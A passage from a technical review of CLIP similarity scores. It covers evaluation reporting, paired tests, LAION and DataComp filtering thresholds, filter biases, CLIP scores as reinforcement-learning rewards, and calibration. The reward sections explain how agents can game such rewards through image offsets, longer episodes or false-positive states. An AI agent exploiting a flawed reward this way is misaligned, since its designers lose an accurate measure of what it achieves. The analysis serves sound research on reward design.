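Hessel and colleagues showed how easily chance can produce a good result on this test by simulating a metric that gives each system a random score and keeping the best of ten attempts. They report an average correlation of 0.91, which looks too high for the procedure they describe. With 12 systems, the rank correlation of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the best of ten should average about 0.45. Even 0.45 is high for random scores, and not far below CLIPScore's actual results. Hessel and colleagues conclude that the test is no longer useful for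 fine comparisons between metrics.

### What a study should report

A reader can reproduce a score described as 2.5 times the cosine from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, averaged over 5,000 named images, with the prefix "A photo depicts" added to each caption, captions cut at the token limit, and images given the standard resizing and central crop. The description should also give the share of captions that exceeded the limit. For models with several sets of trained weights, such as OpenCLIP's, "ViT-B/32" alone doesn't identify the encoder version.

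A system's average score is much easier to interpret next to the average for human captions of the same images and the average for the system's own captions shuffled among the images, both computed with the same settings. Shuffling also checks the evaluation itself. In a test on clip art, Hessel and colleagues deliberately gave CLIPScore the wrong images, and its agreement with human choices fell to 53 percent, the same as for always choosing the longer caption.

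A study that reports agreement with human ratings should state which version of tau it used, whether it averaged the ratings first, which references it removed, and how many judgements each item had. To compare a new system with one from an earlier paper, researchers should rescore the earlier system's captions rather than copy its average. If they publish every image's score, others can change the multiplier, look for outliers and test differences without running the systems again.

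### Testing a difference between two systems

Suppose two captioning systems describe the same $n$ images. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their scores for image $i$, the difference between the systems and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the individual differences. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. If there are several captions per image, they share that image's offset and are not independent, so the researcher should first average the differences within each image.

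Pairing the scores by image makes the test more sensitive, because an image that scores high with every caption raises both $a_i$ and $b_i$ and has little effect on their difference. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the mean difference with 5,000 images per system is 0.0004 for paired scores and 0.0008 when the systems caption different images. Without pairing, the researcher would need more than three times as many images per system for the same precision.

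Under these assumptions, differences of less than about 0.0009 in cosine could easily be due to the choice of images. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* reports that its training method, which uses images without captions, raised the average score of the captioning model Qwen2-VL from 0.2693 to 0.2744 on COCO and from 0.2766 to 0.2774 on CC3M, a collection of web images. With 5,000 images from each dataset, the COCO gain of 0.0051 would be well above the 0.0009 threshold, and the CC3M gain of 0.0008 would be just below it.

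When a paired test compares two systems on the same inputs, the offset of the shared input cancels. Captioning systems share the image, but one can still gain by writing captions that score high with any image. Image generators share the prompt, but one can still gain by producing images that score high with any text. The measured difference includes these gains along with any real improvement in fit.

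A small standard error also doesn't show that people would notice the difference or that it would appear in another setting. On 10,000 COCO prompts, Li, Hu and colleagues' faster method raised Stable Diffusion's CLIPScore from 0.773 to 0.783, a gain of 0.004 in cosine similarity. If the scores vary as assumed above, that is about seven standard errors even without pairing. But the score fell by 0.001 when they combined the method with each of two other image-generation procedures. Two models that predict human preferences also gave conflicting results for the original comparison, with ImageReward scoring the faster version higher and PickScore the standard one. In a study with 18 volunteers, the researchers found the two versions about equally good.

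For comparison, a failed variant from the same study left visible noise in the images and still scored 0.679. Rescoring both sets of images with a second encoder takes minutes and would show whether the gain of 0.010 depends on the encoder. Human raters would need to see both versions next to the prompt to judge whether the images fit their prompts better.

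## Fixed thresholds and rewards built on raw scores

Suppose a program keeps every image-text pair that scores at least 0.28 and discards the rest. The table below shows the result for three invented cases. In the first, matched pairs average 0.30 and mismatched pairs 0.18, as on COCO with ViT-B/32. In the other two, a different encoder or a different kind of material moves both averages by 0.06. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03.

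| Invented case | Average, matched | Average, mismatched | Matched pairs kept | Mismatched pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.18 | 75% | 0.04% |
| Both averages lower | 0.24 | 0.12 | 9% | practically none |
| Both averages higher | 0.36 | 0.24 | 99.6% | 9% |

In every case, a random matched pair has a 99.8 percent chance of outscoring a random mismatched one, so the encoder separates the two groups equally well. Moving the threshold with the averages would restore the results in the first row. If the threshold stays at 0.28, the program discards nine in ten matched pairs in the second case. The failure in the third case is easier to overlook because the program keeps more pairs. If one pair in five is a match, 27 percent of the pairs it keeps are mismatched, compared with 0.2 percent in the first case.

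### LAION's cut-offs

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, used fixed cut-offs to build the best-known open collections of image-text pairs. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped every pair with a cosine below 0.3, a value they chose by looking at examples, which left about 413 million pairs.

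Their paper doesn't name the encoder version, and later accounts disagree about the cut-off. *T-MARS* (2023) gives 0.281 with ViT-B/32, while *Who's in and who's out?* gives 0.3. This small difference matters because, on the web pool described below, ViT-B/32 scores 30 percent of pairs above 0.281 and only 20 percent above 0.300.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) filtered the larger LAION-5B with two encoders, each with its own cut-off. English pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.28 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and all other pairs needed at least 0.26 with a multilingual CLIP model. OpenAI released larger models during the work, but the team kept ViT-B/32 for consistency. The filter removed about 90 percent of 50 billion candidates, leaving 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion with no clear language, often names of products and places. Beaumont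 (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the post announcing the collection, explains that the team again set both cut-offs by inspecting results.

The lower threshold for other languages, 0.26, applies to scores from a different encoder, so it doesn't mean the filter is more lenient. The team used this threshold for more than 100 languages. If correct Korean captions score lower than correct French ones with that encoder, the filter removes a larger share of the Korean captions, and Korean makes up a smaller share of the collection than of the web pages it came from. This would be hard to notice by inspecting a mixed-language sample of the results.

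LAION's original cut-offs still matter. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the LAION collections as the most common data for reproducing CLIP. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that LAION released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs in 2024, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The cleaned version presumably still lacks the pairs that fell below the original cut-offs.

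### Cut-offs checked against labels

A cut-off is easier to defend if someone has compared it with human labels for the same material. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) does this for ViT-B/32 scores between images and the speech that accompanied them. Human annotators and the model each had to pick the true image-utterance pair out of four, and the researchers plotted accuracy against the true pair's score. The fitted curves for people and for the model both indicated a threshold between 0.24 and 0.26, below the cut-off LAION used with the same encoder.

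The human accuracy curve is stronger evidence than the model's, because the model's is nearly built into the test. The model picks the option with the highest score, and when the true pair has a very low score, almost any other option scores higher. The model was therefore right almost 0 percent of the time at low scores, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and almost 100 percent of the time at high scores. People performed at about chance level at low scores and improved more gradually.

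Even within one subject and one encoder, the best cut-off can change with the query. For its search for driving images, *CLIPping the Limits* compares its automatic cut-off with the one that gave the highest F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct with the share of correct images that the search accepts. The paper's cosine distances are converted here to cosines.

| Test case | Best cut-off | F1 at best cut-off | Automatic cut-off | F1 at automatic cut-off |
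|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.924 | 0.245 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.945 | 0.243 | 0.826 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.729 | 0.260 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.844 | 0.221 | 0.843 |

The best thresholds for the four cases span 0.039. In the third case, an error of 0.014 in the threshold lowers F1 from 0.729 to 0.503. A threshold of 0.28 would have been too strict for all four.

### Keeping a fixed share of the pool

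A curator can choose how much data to keep instead of choosing a cosine threshold. *DataComp* (2023) is a benchmark for data filters. Participants choose a subset of CommonPool, which holds up to 12.8 billion pairs, and train a CLIP model on it with a fixed recipe and a fixed number of training examples. Several of the project's own filters keep a set percentage of the pool with the highest CLIP scores. The resulting cut-offs show how much the scores from two of OpenAI's encoders differ on the same data.

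| Share of the pool kept | Cut-off with ViT-B/32 | Cut-off with ViT-L/14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.064 |

A cut-off of 0.28 keeps about 30 percent of the pool with ViT-B/32 but only about 15 percent with ViT-L/14. Subtracting a constant from one encoder's scores wouldn't fix this, because the difference between the two encoders grows from 0.020 to 0.064 down the table. The median web pair scores 0.247 with ViT-B/32, well above the 0.178 of shuffled COCO captions. Many web texts partly fit their images, so the real pool doesn't split cleanly into two groups as the invented one does.

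The researchers chose 30 percent by training models on subsets of different sizes and comparing their accuracy. In the largest experiment, they trained a ViT-L/14 model on 12.8 billion examples, repeating smaller subsets to reach that total. "LAION rule" below means English text and a ViT-B/32 score above 0.28.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Image-text retrieval | Average over 38 tasks |
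|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% with ViT-L/14 | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% and images similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

All three filters beat the whole pool, but the table can't show that a percentage works better than a fixed cosine, because the second and third filters also differ in encoder, language and size. On one pool with one encoder, "top 30 percent" and "above 0.281" are the same filter. They differ only on another pool or with another encoder.

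Beyond the 30 percent cutoff, discarding more pairs does more harm through lost variety and added repetition than the gain in quality makes up for. The cutoff depends on the training budget, and it also doesn't mark where captions stop being correct. In the smallest experiment, with 12.8 million pairs, the filter in the last row averaged 14.4, compared with 17.3 for the top 30 percent alone. In the largest experiment, that filter came first.

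The highest-scoring pairs aren't always the best training data, partly because of words printed in the images. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) shows pairs whose CLIP scores are extremely high but drop to low values when the image is flipped, which presumably makes printed words hard to read. Ranking pairs by the flipped image's score produced better models than ordinary CLIP filtering when the researchers kept 40 percent of the pool or less, especially at 10 and 20 percent. Each point in that comparison comes from a single trained model, so small differences could be chance. A blunter method, which *T-MARS* includes as a baseline, removes every image whose printed text shares five consecutive characters with the caption. It takes about ten times as much computation as masking the text, because it has to read the words as well as find them.

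### What a percentage fixes

Keeping a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pairs selects the same pairs even if all scores shift by the same amount or are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. It sets the size of the dataset but doesn't guarantee its quality, since if every caption in the pool is wrong, every caption in the top 30 percent is wrong too.

Keeping a fixed percentage of the pool also fails to correct offsets that differ within it. Suppose half of a pool has the starting averages above, and both averages are 0.06 lower in the other half. Each half has equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs. Keeping the top 30 percent of the whole pool puts the cut-off at about 0.258. The filter then keeps 92 percent of the matched pairs from the first half but only 27 percent of those from the second, although the data in both halves is equally good.

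A curator who can tell the two halves apart can take the top 30 percent of each, which keeps about 60 percent of the matched pairs in both. But this works only because both halves contain the same share of good pairs. If only one in ten pairs in some language has a correct caption, at least two thirds of that language's top 30 percent will be wrong.

### What similarity filters remove

The audit in *Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's filter, ViT-L/14 with a cut-off of 0.243, to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and compared pass rates, the share of each kind of material that the filter kept. The overall pass rate was 30 percent.

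Pass rates differed widely by language. English accounted for 35.5 percent of a random sample, and 48 percent of the English pairs passed. The remaining pairs must have passed at about 20 percent, which raises English to about 57 percent of the filtered data. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so the lower pass rates in other languages probably reflect both lower scores for correct captions and a weaker ability to tell correct captions from wrong ones. A separate cut-off for each language would correct only for the lower scores.

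The researchers ran face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering, the software labelled 42 percent more faces as male than as female. After filtering, the figure was 64 percent, because pictures with a face labelled male passed about four percentage points more often. A second method, which compares CLIP embeddings with those of a reference set of faces, gave pass rates of 28 percent for men and 25 percent for women.

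Rarer groups didn't always have lower pass rates. By the second method, images grouped with White faces made up two thirds of the sample but passed less often than those grouped with Latino or Black faces. Images grouped with Asian faces passed least often. All these labels come from software with known errors, and some groups have small samples.

Some associations between words and gender also affected the results. Texts containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also contained a word for men, and texts containing "queen" or "girl" when they also contained a word for women. This fits the link between scores and PMI, although the images paired with these texts also differ.

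Stock photo sites passed about 20 percentage points more often than the next category of website. Their captions may really be better, because these sites sell pictures that customers find by searching descriptions. The researchers similarly point out that images of one group of people may come more often from websites with good alt-text.

A high score also does not indicate whether the material is suitable for training. Of 4,104 pairs from websites that a commercial service classed as pornographic, violent or extremist, the filter kept 1,038, or 25 percent, not far below the overall rate. *LAION-5B* warns more broadly in its datasheet that filtering may amplify biases already present in CLIP and on the web.

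### A raw score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Writing a formula that rewards "kneeling" is hard, so researchers have used CLIP to compare a picture of the current state with a description of the goal.

The description stays the same, so the common offset and the description's own offset are constant, but the image offset changes from state to state. If turning towards the camera raises the score with every text by 0.03, and bending the knees raises the fit with "kneeling" by 0.02, the agent gains more by turning. A data filter scores images that mostly already existed, while training pushes an agent towards whatever raises its score. Image offsets that are rare in a filter's data can therefore become common during training.

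Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) nevertheless got good results with the plain cosine in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, each described by one sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each pose, they selected the agent version with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

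The robot succeeded in every episode for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64 percent of episodes for putting its hands on its hips, and in none for standing on one leg or crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the simulated robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not distinguish them from it well enough.

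Success depended on both the rendered image and the encoder. With the simulator's original appearance, the robot knelt successfully in 36 percent of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position to 100 percent. These results required ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time. With ResNet-50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, the success rate was zero.

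### Subtracting a neutral description

Rocamonde and colleagues also propose a correction, *goal-baseline regularisation*. It needs a second description of the environment in its neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $v$ be the image embedding, $g$ the embedding of the goal description and $b$ that of the neutral one, all of length one. The method moves $v$ part of the way towards the line through $b$ and $g$, and rewards closeness to $g$:

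$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(v) + (1-\alpha)\,v - g\right\|^2$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_L(v)$ is the point on the line nearest to $v$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the reward is the raw score $v\cdot g$.

Rocamonde and colleagues explain the correction as removing irrelevant parts of the image embedding. Expanding the square shows what this does to image offsets. Write $\delta = v\cdot g - v\cdot b$ for the difference between the image's two scores, and $D$ for the distance between $g$ and $b$. Then

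$$R = (1-\alpha)^2\,(v\cdot g) + \left[1-(1-\alpha)^2\right]\left[1 - \frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D^2-\delta\right)^2}{2D^2}\right]$$

The reward is a weighted average of the raw score and a term that depends on the image only through $\delta$. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels in $\delta$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the raw score has a weight of one quarter, so an image offset of 0.03 changes the reward by 0.0075. At $\alpha = 1$, the offset has no effect.

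The next table applies the formula to two invented states, with a cosine of 0.9 between the two descriptions.

| | Standing, facing the camera | Kneeling, half turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Score with "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| Score with "a humanoid robot" | 0.320 | 0.270 |
| Difference $\delta$ | −0.010 | 0.020 |
| Reward at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| Reward at $\alpha = 1$ | 0.970 | 0.984 |

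The raw score favours standing. Kneeling gets the higher reward once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.36.

The correction still rewards any feature that raises the score for "kneeling" more than the score for "a humanoid robot", whether or not the robot kneels. The last term also peaks at $\delta = D^2/2$, which is 0.10 in this example, and then falls as $\delta$ increases. The neutral description may also contain something relevant, which is one reason to keep $\alpha$ below 1.

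All the success rates for the eight poses come from $\alpha = 0$, without the correction, so the evidence for it is weaker than those results might suggest. For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the correction made the rewards agree better with human labels of individual states, especially for smaller models, but they didn't show that it made the humanoid robot learn better. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, the correction combined with realistic textures gave a reward that rose smoothly towards the summit. Agents learned the task with these textures at most settings of $\alpha$, but failed with the original, abstract graphics.

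### When an episode can end early

A constant offset doesn't affect which behaviour is best if every episode has the same length. Suppose the reward at step $k$ is $r_k + c$, and the agent values later rewards less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Over $K$ steps it collects

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k r_k + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$$

If $K$ is fixed, the second term is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent's actions affect $K$, a positive $c$ rewards it for making episodes longer and a negative $c$ rewards it for ending them sooner.

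Raw CLIP scores are nearly all positive, so using them as rewards can favor longer episodes over reaching the goal. For example, a task might end when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps, with a score of 0.25 for each ordinary state and 0.31 for the goal. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 collects 5.06, while one that never reaches it collects 25, so the agent earns more by avoiding the goal.

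Subtracting 0.28 from every score reverses the order, so that reaching the goal totals −0.54 and avoiding it totals −3.00. But if the episode also ends when the robot falls over, and the fallen robot scores 0.22, falling at step 5 totals −0.18, which is higher than both. The designer can avoid these problems by giving every episode the same length, so that an agent at the goal keeps collecting its higher score until the end.

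A positive offset can also make a reward look better than it is. In standard CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far. An agent given any positive constant as its reward would learn to keep the pole upright, because longer episodes give more total reward, even though the constant contains no information about the pole. Success on such a task is good evidence for a CLIP reward only when episodes have a fixed length.

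Measures of agreement with human labels can miss this problem. Rocamonde and colleagues use the EPIC distance, which for their tasks is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a label of 1 for goal states and 0 for others. Adding a constant to every reward leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so two rewards with the same EPIC distance can lead to opposite behaviour when episodes can end early.

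### Rewards from negative prompts

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) turned the score into a yes-or-no success signal. They scored the image against the goal description and against descriptions of other goals, called negative prompts, then converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The agent received a reward of 1 if its goal's probability exceeded a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. The episode ended at the first reward or when time ran out.

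This design removes the image offset, which cancels in the softmax, and gives no reward for merely prolonging an episode. The prompt offsets remain, so a goal whose description scores high with most images will trigger the reward too easily.

The threshold also becomes stricter as negative prompts are added, just as a correct caption needs a larger lead in a larger batch. With a temperature of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.9$, the goal must outscore a single negative prompt by 0.022. If the negative prompts all have the same score, the required lead is 0.044 with nine of them and 0.068 with 99. A $\beta$ that worked with one list of prompts can therefore be too strict or too lenient with another. Baumli and colleagues kept the list fixed during training so that the same image always earned the same reward.

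The softmax can also give the goal a high probability when the image fits none of the prompts. If a blank wall scores 0.20 with the goal and 0.15 with each of nine negative prompts, the goal's probability is 94 percent. Adding prompts that describe ordinary failures, such as an empty room, would help. Also requiring a minimum raw score would make the result depend on the image offset and the encoder again.

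Baumli and colleagues tested the design in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift or move objects, and on a simulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. The agent never saw the true reward during training, but its true success rose with the CLIP reward. As CLIP models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they detected success more accurately in recorded episodes and produced better agents. Prompts like "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" also worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because web captions describe pictures and rarely give commands.

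The CLIP reward stayed above the true reward throughout. Baumli and colleagues attribute this to errors in the CLIP reward, but part of the gap could arise because they measured the CLIP reward on training goals and true success on new ones. They didn't see true success fall while the CLIP reward kept rising, which is the usual sign that an agent is exploiting a flawed reward. They limit this finding to the amount of training they did.

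False positives are especially harmful in this design because each one rewards the agent and ends the episode. If each step has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false positive, 39 percent of 500-step episodes will contain one. An agent can also learn to seek out states that trigger false positives. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a false success after 10 steps has a discounted value of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a real success after 50 steps.

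An error rate measured on recorded episodes can be too optimistic, because training changes which states the agent visits. Both sets of experiments described here date from 2023, and newer evidence on this point is hard to find. Rocamonde and colleagues call for independent monitoring of agents trained this way and for tests of how well CLIP rewards withstand optimisation. One easy check is to record each image's score with a neutral description during training. If that score rises along with the score for the goal, the agent is probably gaining reward from image offsets, and people should inspect the states with the highest rewards.

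## Turning a score into a calibrated quantity

A filter with a fixed cut-off relies on two properties of the score. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate good pairs from bad ones, and AUROC and Kendall's tau measure it. *Calibration* is how closely the scores agree with a stated quantity. A score can have one property without the other. For example, if half of all pairs match, a program that outputs "50 percent" for every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good pairs from bad ones.

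Calibration can't make a score distinguish captions that it doesn't already separate. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) compares correct captions with captions whose attributes are swapped. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, the swapped caption is "blue square and orange triangle". On three collections of synthetic scenes, CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score in 56, 51 and 50 percent of cases. A calibrated probability would therefore be close to 50 percent for either caption.

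### Three targets

The *probability of a match* is calibrated if about 80 percent of the pairs that receive a probability of 0.8 really match. The usual test sorts $N$ predictions into bins by value and compares each bin's average probability $\bar p_m$ with its actual share of matches $\bar y_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), which deals with CLIP classifiers, uses both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On a set of yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers are yes, a program that always answers "50 percent" has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a program that is always certain and right scores 0 on both. The Brier score therefore reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

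The *expected human grade* is the average grade that people give to pairs with a given score. It suits captions that are partly right, for which "match" and "mismatch" are too coarse.

A *guaranteed error rate* applies to a decision rule, not to a single score. A user chooses a limit, such as "at most 20 percent of flagged words may be correct", and a procedure finds a threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit with high probability.

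### A logistic map and the share of matches

Take the illustrative bell curves again, with matched pairs averaging 0.30, mismatched pairs 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\pi$ for the share of all pairs that match. Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{match}\mid s)}{P(\text{mismatch}\mid s)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(s-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

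With these numbers, the log-odds are $133.3\,(s-0.24)$ plus the prior log-odds, and a sigmoid turns them into a probability. The last two columns below describe a new domain in which both averages are 0.04 lower.

| Raw score | Half of pairs match | 1 in 100 matches | New domain, half match | New domain, 1 in 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.68 |
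| 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.13 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.28 | 0.995 | 0.68 | over 0.99 | 0.998 |

With the same encoder and the same two bell curves, a score of 0.26 gives a 0.94 probability that a pair matches if half of all pairs match, but 0.13 if one in a hundred does. In the new domain, the same score gives a probability over 0.99 if half of all pairs match. Converting a score to a probability therefore depends on both the domain and the share of pairs that match.

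Users don't know the bell curves, so they fit the slope and intercept by logistic regression on labelled pairs. The fitted slope can be compared with 100, the value it would have if CLIP's logits were exactly PMI plus a constant and the mismatches were random pairs from the training population. Each 0.01 of cosine would then add one nat to the log-odds. The intercept supplies the constant, which training doesn't determine.

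The intercept also absorbs the share of matches in the labelled sample, $\pi_{\text{fit}}$. To use the map on a pool with a share $\pi_{\text{use}}$, the user adds

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}}{1-\pi_{\text{use}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{fit}}}{1-\pi_{\text{fit}}}$$

to the log-odds. This works as long as the scores within each group keep their distribution. It also requires an estimate of the new share, which is hard to get when matches are rare. If 5 of 500 hand-checked pairs match, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, and the probability at a score of 0.26 could lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.25.

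*Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) includes a fit of this kind for deciding whether an object is present in an image. The object detector OWL-ViT labeled 300,000 web images from CC3M for the fit, so any errors in its labels carry over. The fitted probability crosses one half at a cosine of 0.215 for an OpenAI CLIP model and at 0.147 for a model trained on LAION-2B. With only 20,000 images, the crossing point for the OpenAI model was 0.234, but this smaller sample was imbalanced, according to the paper. Changing the share of examples in which the object is present moves the crossing point even if the encoder's scores stay the same, so part of the 0.019 difference may come from a change in the prior.

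### Probabilities from the training formula

A softmax over rival captions needs no labels, and its target is the probability that one candidate is right, given that exactly one of them is. In an ideal model, it amounts to Bayes' rule with equal prior shares for all candidates. If the candidates are not equally common, the user should weight them by their shares $\pi_k$:

$$P(k\mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\,e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

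If a museum owns nine times as many portraits as landscapes, a picture that scores 0.27 with both labels has a 90 percent probability of being a portrait, whereas the ordinary softmax gives 50 percent. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on the Metropolitan Museum's records, points out that these probabilities still depend on the temperature and the list of competing labels.

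A user with labelled images can refit the temperature so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. Refitting never changes which caption ranks first. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of classifying everyday postures, found that one temperature worked well for models trained with CLIP's loss and less well for SigLIP.

SigLIP's probabilities need no rivals, but they include the prior of the training batches, which is the term $-\ln(N-1)$ in the ideal logit. (*FLAM* (2025) derives the same term for sounds and text.) A user can replace that prior with another:

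$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports a scale of 117.3 and a bias of −12.9 for the released SigLIP ViT-B/16. A cosine of 0.03 then gives a logit of −9.4, or a match probability of 0.00008. If the training batches held 32,768 pairs, the same cosine implies a match probability of 0.73 when half of all pairs match and 0.03 when one in a hundred does. Batch size matters because Zhai and colleagues also trained a related model with a million pairs per batch, and its ideal logit for the same image and text is 3.4 nats lower.

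The correction assumes that the mismatched captions encountered in use resemble random captions from the training data. Near misses, such as a caption with one wrong noun, score higher than random captions, so the corrected probability will be too high for them.

CLIP has no such bias to correct, because a constant added to every logit cancels in its loss. *UniCLIP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss that compares images with images as well as with texts, and learns a separate temperature and threshold for each kind of pair. This can put different kinds of pair on a common scale, but it still does not determine the overall level of the scores.

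### Subtracting a random-pair baseline

Someone with many captioned images but no labels can shuffle the captions, average the scores of the shuffled pairs, and subtract this baseline from each raw score. In the worked example, the baseline is 0.18 in the old domain and 0.14 in the new one, so a raw score of 0.26 is 0.08 above the old baseline and 0.12 above the new one. If the logistic map takes this difference as input, it gives the right probability in both domains, apart from the prior. If the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, a thousand shuffled pairs are enough to estimate the baseline to within about 0.002.

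Subtracting the baseline doesn't achieve any of the three targets by itself, because 0.08 is not a probability or a grade. It helps a fitted map transfer between domains, but it fails when matched and mismatched scores shift by different amounts. Suppose the matched average falls to 0.26 while the mismatched average stays at 0.18. The baseline doesn't change, so the old map still gives a probability of 0.06 at a score of 0.22, although the true probability is now 0.50 if matches and mismatches are equally common. Shuffling also works poorly in narrow collections such as normal chest X-rays, where another patient's report may fit the image perfectly well.

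### Centring and standardising

A single baseline removes only the common offset, whereas centring also removes the image and caption offsets. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, arrive at a milder version by letting the mean stand in for all the rivals in CLIP's loss. They subtract half of each mean:

$$s_{\text{DN}} = \left(v-\tfrac12\bar v\right)\cdot\left(t-\tfrac12\bar t\right)$$

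Multiplying this out gives a quarter of the common offset, half of the image offset, half of the caption offset and all of the interaction. The interaction keeps its unit because the formula doesn't rescale the vectors to length one afterwards.

The method needs only unlabelled images and texts from the target collection. In classification tests of a closely related variant, which averages the new score with the plain one, using means from 100 samples instead of the whole test set lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The table shows results for ViT-B/32. THumB is another collection of human-graded captions.

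| Test | Plain score | Half of each mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert, tau times 100 | 51.4 | 54.3 |
| Flickr8K-CF, tau times 100 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| THumB, tau times 100 | 19.9 | 23.5 |
| COCO, right image ranked first | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Stanford Cars accuracy | 58.6% | 57.5% |

The gains in agreement with human grades are large for such a simple change, and they suggest that part of each offset is noise when users grade single pairs. The two losses suggest that offsets can also carry information. All of these figures measure discrimination, and Zhou and colleagues don't test whether a centred score means the same thing in two collections. The means come from one collection, so a user who adds different material has to estimate them again.

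Standardising goes one step further and divides by the spread. For a text $y$,

$$z(x,y) = \frac{s(x,y)-m_y}{\sigma_y}$$

where $m_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the text's scores with a set of reference images. The same formula works for an image with a set of reference texts. With random reference images, $z$ measures how unusual the score is for this text. With reference images that match the text, it shows how the score compares with those of genuine matches.

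BLISS, the anomaly detector of Goodge and colleagues, uses matching images. It improves when it also accounts for similarity to a general dictionary, but the size of the gain depends on the task. This step raised AUROC from 82.6 to 89.4 with 20 normal classes from CIFAR-100, but only from 97.8 to 99.1 with a single normal class from CIFAR-10.

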